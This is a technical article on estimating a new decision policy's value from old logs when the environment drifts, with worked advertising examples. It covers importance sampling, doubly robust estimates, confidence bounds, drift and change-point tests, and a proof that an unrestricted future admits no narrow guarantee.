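# Estimating a policy's future value from old logs when the environment drifts

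## What logs can tell about a new policy, and the assumption behind it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new decision rule would perform, using records of decisions that a different rule made. A website can use it to estimate how many clicks a new way of choosing advertisements would bring, before any visitor sees the change. A hospital can use it to compare a proposed dosing rule with past practice without trying the rule on patients. The technique draws on statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and rewards. People use it when a live trial would be costly or unethical.

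A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Every off-policy problem involves two policies. The *logging policy* generated the logs, and the *evaluation policy* is the new one to be assessed. Logs divide into *episodes*, which are self-contained runs of decisions such as one website visit or one day of treatment. An episode's *return* is its total reward; some applications discount later rewards so that they count for less. The *value* of a policy in episode i, written J_i, is its expected return in that episode. Most authors assume that a policy has the same value in every episode, so they drop the subscript.

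A log shows what followed from the action taken, but not what would have followed from the alternatives. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a site that shows a visitor one advertisement and learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but nothing about the others. Averaging the logged returns therefore gives the value of the logging policy, and finding the new policy's value takes more work.

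### Importance sampling

Suppose a site can show advertisement A or advertisement B. The logging policy shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 to every visitor. In 100 visits, A gets 8 clicks from 80 showings and B gets 6 clicks from 20, so the logged average is 0.14 clicks per visit. The evaluation policy reverses the probabilities, showing A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Since B drew clicks three times as often as A, the evaluation policy should do better, and importance sampling estimates by how much.

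Write π(a) for the probability of action a under the evaluation policy, β(a) for its probability under the logging policy, and r(a) for its expected reward. Then

$$J=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)=\sum_a \beta(a)\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\right]r(a).$$

The second sum is an average under the logging policy, the policy that produced the data. The analyst can therefore estimate it by multiplying each logged reward by the ratio in brackets, the *importance weight*, and averaging the results. Here the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. The 8 clicks on A count as 2, the 6 clicks on B count as 24, and the estimate is 26/100 = 0.26. Weighting the observed click rates by the new policy's probabilities gives the same answer, 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26.

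Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) applied the idea to episodes with many steps in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities of starting in a given state and of moving from one state to the next. When the analyst divides the episode's probability under one policy by its probability under the other, the environment's probabilities cancel, leaving the product of the action ratios, one for each step. The method is attractive because it needs no model of how visitors or patients behave, only the action probabilities, which the operator of the logging policy can record.

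The logging policy must, however, have given some probability to every action that the evaluation policy might take. This is the *support condition*. If the logging policy in the example had always shown A, each click would have a weight of 0.2, and the estimate would settle near 0.02 instead of 0.26, because the logs would contain none of the clicks that B would have drawn. More logs of the same kind would not help. The condition rules out some common systems. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which pick the action with the highest optimistic estimate, violate it because they choose deterministically given the past.

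Long episodes cause a different problem. An episode with a ratio of 4 at each of twenty steps has a weight of 4^20, or about 10^12, but would almost never appear in the logs. If every step offered the choice between A and B above, a typical logged episode would contain sixteen As and four Bs, and its weight would be about 6 in 100 million. The average weight over all possible episodes is still exactly 1, but nearly all of that average comes from episodes too rare to appear. An estimate from a realistic log therefore tends to be far too low until the log includes one heavily weighted episode, which makes the estimate far too high.

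*Per-decision* weights reduce this problem. A click at step 3 cannot depend on what the policy does at step 4, so Precup and her co-authors weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. The estimate stays unbiased because the omitted ratios average 1 whatever came before (in the example, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1). A reward at the first step now has a weight of at most 4, though a reward at the twentieth can still have a weight of 10^12. Another remedy divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This introduces some bias, which disappears as the data grow. But one enormous weight can no longer dominate, because it also appears in the denominator. In the experiments of 2000, on 100 randomly generated environments, the plain estimator converged slowly and varied widely, and the version divided by the sum of the weights did much better.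 One test condition was the reversal used here, 80–20 against 20–80.

The choice of logging policy can affect an estimate's accuracy more than the choice of formula. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) reports a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations. In it, 1,000 observations from a logging policy concentrated on promising items gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 observations from one that chose uniformly at random.

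### Doubly robust estimates

Another way to evaluate a policy is to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action, and to average its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. Such estimates vary little, but if the model is wrong they are wrong too, however long the log. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision in situation x, each logged visit contributes

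$$\hat r(x,\pi)+w\,\bigl(R-\hat r(x,a)\bigr),$$

where the first term is the predicted reward under the evaluation policy, w is the weight, R is the observed reward and the last term is the prediction for the action taken. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that the bias depends on the product of the reward model's error and the error in the logging probabilities, so that either one being accurate is enough. They also split the variance into parts. One part, a penalty for using weights, grows with the square of the whole expected reward under plain importance sampling, but only with the square of the model's error under the doubly robust formula.

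In the advertising example, a reward model that correctly predicts 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B lowers the variance per visit from 0.90 to 0.68. The remaining 0.68 comes from the randomness of the clicks, multiplied by the weights, and no reward model can remove it.

The 2011 experiments covered classification tasks built from public benchmark datasets and the estimation of average user visits to an Internet portal. More recently, *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six advertisement-ranking policies on production traffic at Meta. The average error in estimated value was about 2% for doubly robust estimates, 4% for importance sampling and 12–14% for reward models alone. Meta's system does not record action probabilities, so the weights came from a classifier trained to predict which policy had produced each impression. Still, the best method picked the top policy among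 five candidates only 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, because the candidates were nearly tied and an error of 2% is too large to separate them.

### From an estimate to an interval

An estimate of 0.26 from 100 visits could differ from the true value by chance. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and its *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true value. If the same logging exercise were repeated many times, an interval with 95% coverage would contain the true value in at least 95% of the runs. For an ordinary interval, this guarantee holds when the sample size is fixed in advance, but not when an analyst keeps adding data until the result looks conclusive.

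The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only independent observations and a known range. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the one-sided version. For an interval with error probability δ split between its two sides, the half-width is

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where a and b are the smallest and largest possible observations and n is their number. A click is worth 0 or 1 and the largest weight is 4, so the weighted rewards lie between 0 and 4. With δ = 0.05 and 100 visits, the half-width is 4 × √(3.69/200) = 0.54. The interval runs from below zero to 0.80 and says almost nothing. With 10,000 visits the half-width is 0.054, and an estimate of 0.26 comes with an interval from 0.21 to 0.31. It takes roughly 2,050 visits to bring the half-width down to 0.12, the gap between the new policy's estimate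 and the logged average.

The width of a Hoeffding interval depends on the largest possible weight, even if that weight hardly ever occurs. Waudby-Smith and co-authors describe a trial in which most patients receive the new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1000. Most weights are 5 or less, but the largest is 1000, so the interval is 200 times as wide as it would be without the high-risk group. Empirical Bernstein bounds avoid much of this widening by using the observed variance, but they need enough data to improve on Hoeffding's. In the advertising example, a standard version gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's with 100 visits (a half-width of 0.70) and a clearly narrower one with 10,000 (0.032).

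For long episodes, bounds based on the range of possible weighted returns become too loose to be useful. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used 100,000 twenty-step episodes from a simplified version of mountain car, a standard benchmark. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed weighted return was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 10^9.4. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on a value that cannot be negative. The paper instead caps the weighted returns at a threshold before computing the bound. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. Choosing the threshold on one twentieth of the data and applying an empirical Bernstein bound to the rest gave a lower bound of 0.154.

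Their second test shows how much data such a guarantee can require. They built a simulator from the records of a large company's website, where users clicked on about 0.38% of advertisements. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per twenty-step episode and the new one about 0.086. They needed 2 million episodes to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its value was then 0.077.

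Work since then has mostly looked for narrower intervals. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe bounds like the 2015 one as often too conservative. They estimate a model of the environment, generate artificial episodes from it, and use the spread of the resulting estimates to set the interval. In simulations, their intervals were narrower in most settings. However, their guarantee is weaker, since coverage approaches 95% only as the number of episodes grows, whereas the 2015 bound holds at any sample size.

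### Where stationarity enters

An environment is *stationary* if its reward and transition probabilities are the same in every episode. *Drift* is any change in them between episodes, gradual or sudden. Importance weighting within a single episode does not need stationarity, because the environment's factors are the same for both policies in that episode and cancel. Under the support condition, the weighted return of episode i is an unbiased estimate of J_i, with or without drift.

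The assumption comes in at the next step, when the analyst averages the weighted returns and treats the result as the policy's value. In the 2015 proof, the assumption is that every weighted return has the same mean, μ. Dudík, Erhan and their co-authors explicitly assume that the distribution of rewards "does not change over time". Without this assumption, Hoeffding's inequality still holds for independent episodes, but the interval covers the average of J_1 to J_n, which may differ from the policy's future value.

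Suppose instead that A's click rate stays at 0.1 while B's falls steadily from 0.55 to 0.05 over the 10,000 visits. B's average rate is still 0.3, so the expected totals are the same as before. The estimate is again about 0.26, and the interval again runs from 0.21 to 0.31. But by the last visit the evaluation policy is worth only 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, while the logging policy, which shows B less often, is worth 0.09. The new policy looks almost twice as good as the old one in the logs, but it would get fewer clicks from the day of launch. Ten times as much data of the same kind would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 0.06.

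Narrow intervals require many episodes, and the longer those take to collect, the more the environment can drift. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day would need at least several days to collect the 2 million episodes in the advertising study, and a smaller site might need a year.

The assumption remains standard in industry. In May 2026, Douglas and co-authors, one of whom works at Spotify, wrote about choosing among recommendation systems for a streaming platform whose catalogue and user preferences they describe as continually evolving.

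In their model, however, users and circumstances come from a "stationary distribution", and the chance that a given user streams a given item has no time index. The circumstances include the time of day and the day of the week, so the model can account for daily and weekly patterns, but not for a change in taste from spring to autumn. Malmir and colleagues make the related assumption that an impression has the same reward distribution whichever policy produced it. Their error figures come from policies that ran side by side in one A/B test, so they measure accuracy for that period and not for the following month.

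Wang and colleagues test their method on an environment they call "nonstationary", meaning that its probabilities differ between the steps of an episode. Every episode starts afresh in the same environment, so the environment does not drift in the sense used here.

### Three targets

When J_i can vary, "the value of the policy" can refer to different quantities. One is the average over the logged period, (J_1 + … + J_n)/n, which is how much the new policy would have earned on average had it run instead. In the drifting example, this is 0.26. Another is the value at the end of the logs, J_n, which is 0.06 in the example. Few episodes provide direct evidence about J_n, so an estimate has to use earlier ones too, and the further back they go, the more drift affects the estimate.

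Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs its value in a future episode, J_{n+k}, where k is the *forecast horizon*, the number of episodes between the end of the logs and that episode. The logs in the example do not determine this value. If B's click rate keeps falling for another tenth of the logged period, it reaches zero and the policy's value is 0.02. If B's click rate recovers to 0.55, the value is 0.46. All these quantities would be equal without drift, but with drift they are equal only by coincidence.

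Standard practice is to estimate a policy's average reward over the logged period and use that as the forecast. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual estimators, including doubly robust ones, value a policy as if it had run in the past and then apply the result to the future. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes an example from Pinterest. The team trained its model on 14 days of randomized logs and used a separate 7-day period for evaluation. For each candidate policy, it averaged the rewards from requests where the candidate would have chosen the logged action, then compared the result with the production policy to select a model. Keeping the periods apart guards against a model that has merely memorized its training days,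 but the estimate is still an average over one past week.

Forecasting methods often keep the estimates separate instead of averaging them. This gives a *value series*, with one estimate per past episode or period of what the evaluation policy would have earned then. In the example, the series would fall from 0.46 to 0.06, a decline that the average of 0.26 does not show. The series is noisy because each estimate rests on little data, and extending it requires an assumption about how the environment changes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) warns that if the changes can be arbitrary, it may be impossible to say anything informative about future performance.

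### Passive, active and hybrid drift

The cause of the drift also matters. *Passive* drift does not depend on the actions taken, as when listeners want different music in December or a hospital moves to a better building. *Active* drift is a result of past actions. A robot that runs instead of walking wears out its motors and performs worse the next day, whichever gait it then chooses. *Hybrid* drift has both kinds of cause, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that almost all systems that interact with people drift this way. For example, a recommender's users change both for their own reasons and in response to what it has shown them.

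Under passive drift, the environment in episode i would have been the same whichever policy had been running, so J_i is what the evaluation policy would have earned in that episode. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow rewards and situations to change over time in almost any way, provided that the changes do not depend on earlier actions or rewards. Under active drift, the weighted return of episode i estimates only what the evaluation policy would earn if it took over for that one episode, in an environment that the logging policy had already shaped. For example, logs from a robot that mostly ran would show the value of walking declining because running had worn down its motors. A robot that had walked from the start would have had much less wear.

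## Checking the logs for drift

A plain average over old logs lags behind a value that drifts. Suppose the evaluation policy is the one already running, so every importance weight is 1, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The policy's value starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.00002 per episode. After n episodes the value has fallen by about 0.00002n and the average by half as much, so the average is too high by about 0.00001n. The error is 0.01 after 1,000 episodes and 0.1 after 10,000.

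Over the same stretch, the half-width of the 95% Hoeffding interval shrinks from 0.043 to 0.014. After 1,000 episodes the half-width is still larger than the error. After 10,000 the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.41, but the policy's current value is 0.30. The error overtakes the half-width at about 2,600 episodes. After that, the interval misses the current value more often than not, and more data makes a miss more likely. Wider intervals only delay this, to about 6,700 episodes when weighted returns lie between 0 and 4, as in the advertising example. If the value rises instead of falling, the average is too low by the same amounts.

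### Three years of orders per visit

Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) looked for drift in three years of records from the website of a company that used Adobe's marketing software, and reported the results in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*. They measured orders per visit, because a click without a sale has no value in itself. They set the evaluation policy equal to the logging policy, which made every weight 1 and removed the noise that weighting adds.

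Orders per visit rose considerably over the three years, so a plain average would have forecast too few. A t-test comparing the first 500 days with the second 500 gave a p-value below 0.005. This means that if the expected return were the same in both periods, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than one in 200 comparisons. The t-test assumes independent observations, so the p-value is too small if neighbouring days resemble each other, but the rise is also clear in the plot.

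Their remedy was to forecast the value series with an ARIMA model, a standard tool that predicts the next point of a series from its recent values, its recent changes and the model's own recent errors. They compared ARIMA with the running average by using each to predict every point from the points before it, a form of rolling backtest. The test used data from three companies' websites and a simulated mountain car whose acceleration weakened with each episode, by about 31% over 20,000 episodes. This drift was passive because the weakening depended on the episode number, not on how the car was driven. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

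| Data | Drift | Running average | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | Large | 0.0068 | 0.0033 |
| Second company | Mild | 0.00029 | 0.00025 |
| Third company | Little | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Simulated car | Steady wear | 68.2 | 17.2 |

These errors are distances from the next estimate in the series, because nobody knows the true value. If ŷ is the prediction, y the next estimate and J the true value, and the noise in y is unrelated to the prediction, then

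$$E\left[(\hat y-y)^2\right]=E\left[(\hat y-J)^2\right]+\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

The noise term inflates both methods' errors, but it is the same for both, so it does not affect their ranking and cancels when one squared error is subtracted from the other. For the first company, the difference shows that the running average was off by at least 0.0059 orders per visit, and ARIMA's mean squared error was about three quarters lower than the running average's. For the third company, the errors of 0.012 could be almost entirely noise, so the tie is weak evidence about which method was closer to the truth.

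The comparison covers only the next point in each series, and Thomas and colleagues give no interval around the ARIMA forecast. Some newer methods still assume a constant value, including the one in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026). The paper lists a changing population, novelty and fatigue as reasons the assumption may fail.

### Plotting the value series

The easiest check is to plot the value series. The analyst splits the logs into consecutive blocks, averages the weighted returns in each block, and plots the averages with their standard errors. Larger blocks give smaller standard errors. In the previous section's drifting advertising example, the new policy's value fell from 0.46 to 0.06 over 10,000 visits, and a single weighted click had a standard deviation of about 0.95. The standard error is therefore about 0.095 for a block of 100 visits and about 0.03 for a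 block of 1,000. Since the value drops by 0.04 from one block of 1,000 to the next, neighbouring blocks are hard to tell apart, but the decline across all ten is clear.

Many analysts plot a moving average instead, as Thomas and colleagues did. This makes the series easier to read but can create false patterns. Two neighbouring points of a 100-visit moving average share 99 visits, so the curve rises and falls smoothly even when nothing in the environment changes. Separate blocks avoid this problem and are the better input for the next check.

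### Autocorrelation

The *autocorrelation* of a series measures how closely its points resemble the points h steps later. For a series X with mean μ,

$$\mathrm{ACF}_h=\frac{E\left[(X_{t+h}-\mu)(X_t-\mu)\right]}{E\left[(X_t-\mu)^2\right]}.$$

Thomas and colleagues recommend checking the autocorrelation to establish that drift is present before forecasting. The autocorrelation drops to zero quickly as the lag h grows in a stationary series, but falls slowly in a drifting one. Statistical software usually draws a band of about ±2/√m around zero, where m is the number of points. Values outside the band suggest that the series is not just independent noise around a constant.

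Noise can keep this check from detecting drift. In the advertising example, the value falls by 87%, but the autocorrelation between neighbouring visits is only about 0.015, inside the ±0.02 band for 10,000 points. Averaging the same visits in blocks of 100 raises the autocorrelation to about 0.6, far outside the ±0.2 band for 100 points.

Autocorrelation also does not show what kind of change is occurring. Suppose the value wanders around a fixed mean, and each point keeps 95% of the previous point's deviation from it. The autocorrelation ten steps apart is then still 0.6, and its plot can look much like that of a steady decline. But the wandering value keeps returning to its mean, so the long-run average is a sensible forecast for the distant future. That forecast would be badly wrong for a steadily declining value.

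Recent jumps are easy to miss. A jump that affects only the last 5% of the record adds about a fifth as much to the autocorrelation as the same jump halfway through. But the recent jump matters more to someone about to deploy a policy, because the first 95% of the record comes from an environment that no longer exists.

### Testing for a change point

A formal test can check for a jump at every possible date. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* for logs that track many people over the same period. It checks for a jump in the *optimal Q-function*, which gives the expected discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and making the best possible decisions afterwards.

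For each candidate date u, the analyst estimates this function once from the data before u and once from the data after it. The test statistic is

$$\max_u\;\sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(a,s)}\left|\hat Q_{\text{before}}(a,s)-\hat Q_{\text{after}}(a,s)\right|,$$

where T₀ and T are the start and end of the data and the sum runs over the n logged pairs of action and state. The square root is 0.5 for a date in the middle and 0.3 for a date one tenth of the way in, so the statistic gives less weight to comparisons in which one side has little data. The search leaves out dates very close to either end. Li and colleagues also offer two versions that use the largest difference over all pairs instead of the average.

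To get a p-value, they multiply the fitted function's prediction errors by random noise, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of recomputed statistics that exceed the original.

The test's guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action.
- People's records are independent and follow the same probabilities, so any change affects everyone at the same time.
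- The logging policy covers the available actions well enough, and the influence of past states fades.
- The fitted functions can approximate the true one closely.
- In every state, one action is better than all others by a clear margin.

Even then, the false-alarm rate only approaches its nominal level, such as 5%, as the data grow. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the discrepancy that shrinks, at best, in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of observations. Halving the bound therefore takes at least 256 times as much data, though the actual discrepancy may be much smaller than the bound.

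To date the latest change, the analyst first tests only the most recent data, then extends the window backwards until the test rejects stationarity. The analyst then treats the last window that passed as stationary. In simulations with 25 or 100 people, 100 time points and a change at the midpoint, the test kept false alarms under control and detected abrupt changes more readily than gradual ones. In the paper's 2022 version, Li and colleagues also simulated a medical study with 100 people, 50 time points and a change at time 25. In that simulation, however, the test rejected too often when its window began exactly at the change, because people's first few states afterwards still reflected the old conditions. Most estimates of the date were near 30. An estimate five steps late wastes some usable data but still excludes data from before the change.

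The real study followed medical interns in the United States for 26 weeks in 2018. Each week, an app had a 1/4 probability of sending each intern a message encouraging physical activity, and a wristband counted steps. Li and colleagues searched the first 22 weeks for changes in each medical specialty separately, because work schedules differ between specialties and a change in one may not occur in another.

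The test detected a change about six weeks before the end of this period among 141 interns in emergency medicine, and about five weeks before the end among 211 in pediatrics. It detected no change among 125 interns in family practice. The pediatric p-values fell and then rose again as the window grew, which suggests at least two changes, with conditions after the second resembling those before the first.

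They then learned a new messaging policy from only the data after the latest change and compared it with one learned from all 22 weeks. Based on the remaining four weeks, they estimated that dropping the older data gained about 130 to 170 steps a day in emergency medicine but lost about 40 to 110 in pediatrics. The older pediatric data came partly from conditions like the current ones, so dropping them did more harm than good. Finding a change is therefore not enough to decide how much old data to keep.

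This test does not directly check whether the value of a given evaluation policy has changed. Suppose two states are equally good under optimal decisions, but the evaluation policy handles only one of them well. If more people move into the other state, the optimal Q-function stays the same while the evaluation policy's value falls. Conversely, the test may reject stationarity because of a change in states the evaluation policy rarely reaches. Li and colleagues chose the optimal Q-function because they wanted to learn a good policy and testing every policy's Q-function would be impractical. Wang, Shi and Wu (2023), in *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making*, proposed a doubly robust alternative that uses a model of the environment. An analyst evaluating one policy should also look at that policy's value series.

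### Rewards, people and the logging policy

Logs can change because rewards change, because different people appear in them, or because the operator changes the logging policy. For a single decision, the value of the evaluation policy in episode i is

$$J_i=\sum_x p_i(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r_i(x,a),$$

where p_i(x) is the probability that someone arrives in situation x, and r_i(x,a) is the expected reward of action a there. Changes in r_i or p_i can change the value. The logging policy does not appear in the formula at all, so a change in it is not drift in the environment, although it can look like drift in the logs.

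In the advertising example, suppose the click rates stay constant at 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. If the site switches from showing A 80% of the time to showing B 80% of the time, its raw click rate rises from 0.14 to 0.26, though visitors behave as before. Importance weighting removes this effect if the analyst uses the probabilities that applied at each visit. An analyst who applies the old probabilities to the new visits gets an estimate of 0.965 for a policy whose true value is 0.26. A simple safeguard is to check the average weight, which should be close to 1 in every block but would be 3.25 here.

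The three-year record of orders is ambiguous in the same way. With every weight equal to 1, a better targeting rule introduced during those years would raise orders per visit even if customers had not changed. Li and colleagues point out that a detector from 2020, which tracks the overall distribution of states and rewards, may also react to a change in the logging policy when the environment has not changed.

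A change in who appears is the easiest to check, because the analyst can compare the recorded situations in early and late blocks without weighting. To isolate a change in rewards, the analyst has to compare similar people who received the same action at different times. This is harder when the logging policy learns from earlier results, because the records are then not independent. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) presents a test for this case. The test generates alternative logs that would be possible if rewards did not depend on time, and weights each one using the probabilities with which the logging algorithm would have chosen its actions. It then checks whether the real log is unusual among them. The test's guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate holds at any sample size, but the analyst must know the logging algorithm.

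Tutoring systems show how these changes can occur together. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) studied four sets of tutoring logs, including nearly 3 million answers from 100,000 students on Pix, a platform that teaches digital skills. Wrong answers earned zero reward, and correct answers earned more on harder exercises. Pix gave students harder exercises as they progressed, so the logging policy changed from round to round.

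The mix of students changed too. Late rounds contain only students who kept going, who may be more motivated or able than the rest. Even the same students' measured ability can shift, because ability estimates stay close to the average when students have few answers and spread out as they answer more. Girard and colleagues reweight the logs to a common mix of students, but they treat each student's ability as fixed, so their method cannot separate a change in rewards caused by learning from the other changes.

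Girard and colleagues used the logs from all rounds to estimate the value of the policy that Pix followed in the last round, and compared the results with that round's reference value of 1.981. Plain importance sampling gave 1.781, about 10% too low, while the version that divides by the sum of the weights gave 2.171, about 10% too high. They explain that the last-round policy would rarely choose the easy exercises of the early rounds, so those exercises receive small weights. Plain importance sampling still counts them in its denominator, which lowers the estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights shifts the emphasis to the late rounds, where rewards are higher.

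This explains the low estimate better than the high one. The ratio of the two estimates equals the average weight, which is 0.82 instead of 1, so the logs probably contain too few of the hard exercises that would have received large weights in early rounds. But a shift towards the late rounds should bring the estimate closer to 1.981, not past it. A reward model that used no weights also gave a high figure, 2.151. Girard and colleagues had to estimate the logging probabilities and the reference value from data, and errors in either could explain the rest. On the other three sets of logs, where this problem was milder, the two weighted estimates for the existing policy were within 2% of each other. A large gap between them is therefore a useful warning about the weights, but it is not evidence that the environment has drifted.

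### What a passed test leaves open

A test may find no drift simply because there is too little data. In the earlier example, the value falls by 0.00002 per episode. Suppose that each return is 0 or 1, and that an analyst compares the first half of the logs with the second half, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. After 1,000 episodes, the test detects the drift about 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. After 10,000 episodes, it almost always detects it.

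In between, at 2,600 episodes, the error of the plain average overtakes the Hoeffding half-width, but the test detects the drift only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the analyst sees nothing wrong and reports an interval that misses the current value about half the time. Drift this slow can still lead an operator to replace a policy with a worse one.

A confidence interval for the difference between the two halves is more informative than "no drift detected" alone. After 1,000 episodes, the interval extends about 0.06 on either side of the observed difference, so even if the two halves had identical averages, the data would be compatible with a drop six times as large as the actual one.

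Change-point tests have trouble detecting changes near the end of the record because there is too little later data to compare. In the interns' study, the shortest window Li and colleagues tested was five weeks, so they had to assume that nothing changed in the final four weeks, which they used to judge the new policies.

Some changes leave no trace in the logs. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) distinguishes this case from low statistical power and proposes active interventions to reveal such changes. For example, if a site has stopped showing advertisement B, its logs look the same whether B's click rate has held steady or collapsed. To detect the difference, the site has to show B to a few visitors again.

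Interventions during the logged period cannot reveal changes that happen later, because two environments that differ only after the last logged episode produce the same plots, autocorrelations and p-values.

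## Why nothing can be guaranteed about an unrestricted future

Logs end before the new policy would start. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that this alone can make a guarantee impossible, unless the analyst assumes something about how the environment changes. If the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's value in a future episode could be anything between the worst and best possible outcomes, whatever the logs contain. Their argument is informal, but a short proof makes it exact and gives the minimum width of a valid interval.

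### The proof

Suppose that every return lies between a and b, so every policy's value does too. An analyst has logs from episodes 1 to n and wants an interval C for J_{n+k}, the evaluation policy's value k episodes after the logs end. The analyst may use any rule to compute C from the logs, including a randomized one, but C must contain J_{n+k} with probability at least 1−α in every possible environment.

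Take any past, stationary or drifting. For each number v between a and b, imagine an environment with that past in which episode n+k yields a return of v whatever anyone does. Every policy's value in that episode is then v. These environments differ only after the logs end, so the logs have the same distribution in all of them, and so does C. Coverage in the environment with future value v requires C to contain v with probability at least 1−α. Since C does not depend on which of these environments is the real one,

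$$P(v\in C)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every } v \text{ between } a \text{ and } b.$$

The width of an interval is the integral of a function that equals 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. Taking the expectation inside the integral gives

$$E[\text{width of } C]\;\ge\;\int_a^b P(v\in C)\,dv\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)(b-a).$$

In the advertising example, the value lies between 0 and 1 click per visit, so a 95% interval for an unrestricted future must have an expected width of at least 0.95. The Hoeffding interval from 10,000 visits ran from 0.21 to 0.31. If all possible future values were equally likely, an interval that narrow would contain the true value only about a tenth of the time. More data would not reduce the minimum width, because the proof holds for any number of episodes.

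Suppose the policy's future value can be anywhere from a to b. Any rule that guarantees an interval containing that value with probability at least 1−α must have an expected width of at least (1−α)(b−a), however much data it uses. A rule that ignores the data achieves this minimum. It reports the whole range from a to b with probability 1−α and an empty interval otherwise, so its interval contains each possible value with probability exactly 1−α.

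A lower bound on its own has the same problem. In the environment where the future value is a, the bound is correct only if it is at most a, so it must be that low with probability at least 1−α whatever the logs contain. The lower bound in the 2015 advertising study by Thomas and co-authors was valid because their simulator never changed. On a live website, the same calculation would not guarantee a valid bound if users lost interest in the advertisements a month later.

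### The same limit in statistical prediction

A closely related result comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a model's past errors to set the width of its prediction intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10–15 mmHg. Conformal methods can make such statements correct for 95% of patients on average, with almost no assumptions about the data. But the statements could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are correct often enough for older patients.

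Guaranteeing 95% coverage for each patient's exact characteristics is much harder. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives an early proof that the expected size of the prediction set must then be at least 1−α times the whole range of outcomes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the pointwise version, in which the set must contain each possible outcome with probability at least 1−α. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the result from hypothesis testing theory and notes that the same data-free rule achieves the minimum.

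These proofs take more work, because the logged patients and the new one come from the same population. They rely on the new patient's exact characteristics never appearing in the logs, so outcomes at that point could be completely different. Barber and colleagues note that assuming smoothness, meaning that similar patients have similar outcomes, makes useful intervals possible as the data grow. A future episode also has no data, so an analyst needs a comparable assumption to connect it to the past.

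One kind of guarantee holds under arbitrary change. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) observes the outcome of each prediction, then aims for a wider interval after a miss and a narrower one after a success. In the long run, its share of misses approaches the chosen level however the environment changes. This does not guarantee any particular prediction. A rule that repeatedly reports the whole range 19 times and then an empty interval once is also correct 95% of the time. The method also needs to observe the outcome after each prediction, which is impossible for a policy that nobody has deployed.

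### What the limit means for deployment

Someone who only has to choose between two policies may not need an interval. Chandak and colleagues define a safety guarantee for this decision. An algorithm takes the logs and returns a policy, which may be the existing one. With probability at least 1−α, the returned policy must do at least as well in a given future episode as a known safe policy, such as the treatment a doctor originally prescribed.

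Suppose that each episode consists of one decision and that the safe policy always shows advertisement A. In one possible future, A always gets a click in episode n+k and every other advertisement gets none. The safe policy is then worth 1 and any policy that sometimes shows another advertisement is worth less, so the algorithm can meet the guarantee only by returning the safe policy with probability at least 1−α. The logs have the same distribution whichever future follows, so the algorithm must do this in every environment with the same past. With α = 0.05, it would have to return the safe policy at least 95% of the time even if B had three times as many clicks as A over ten million logged visits.

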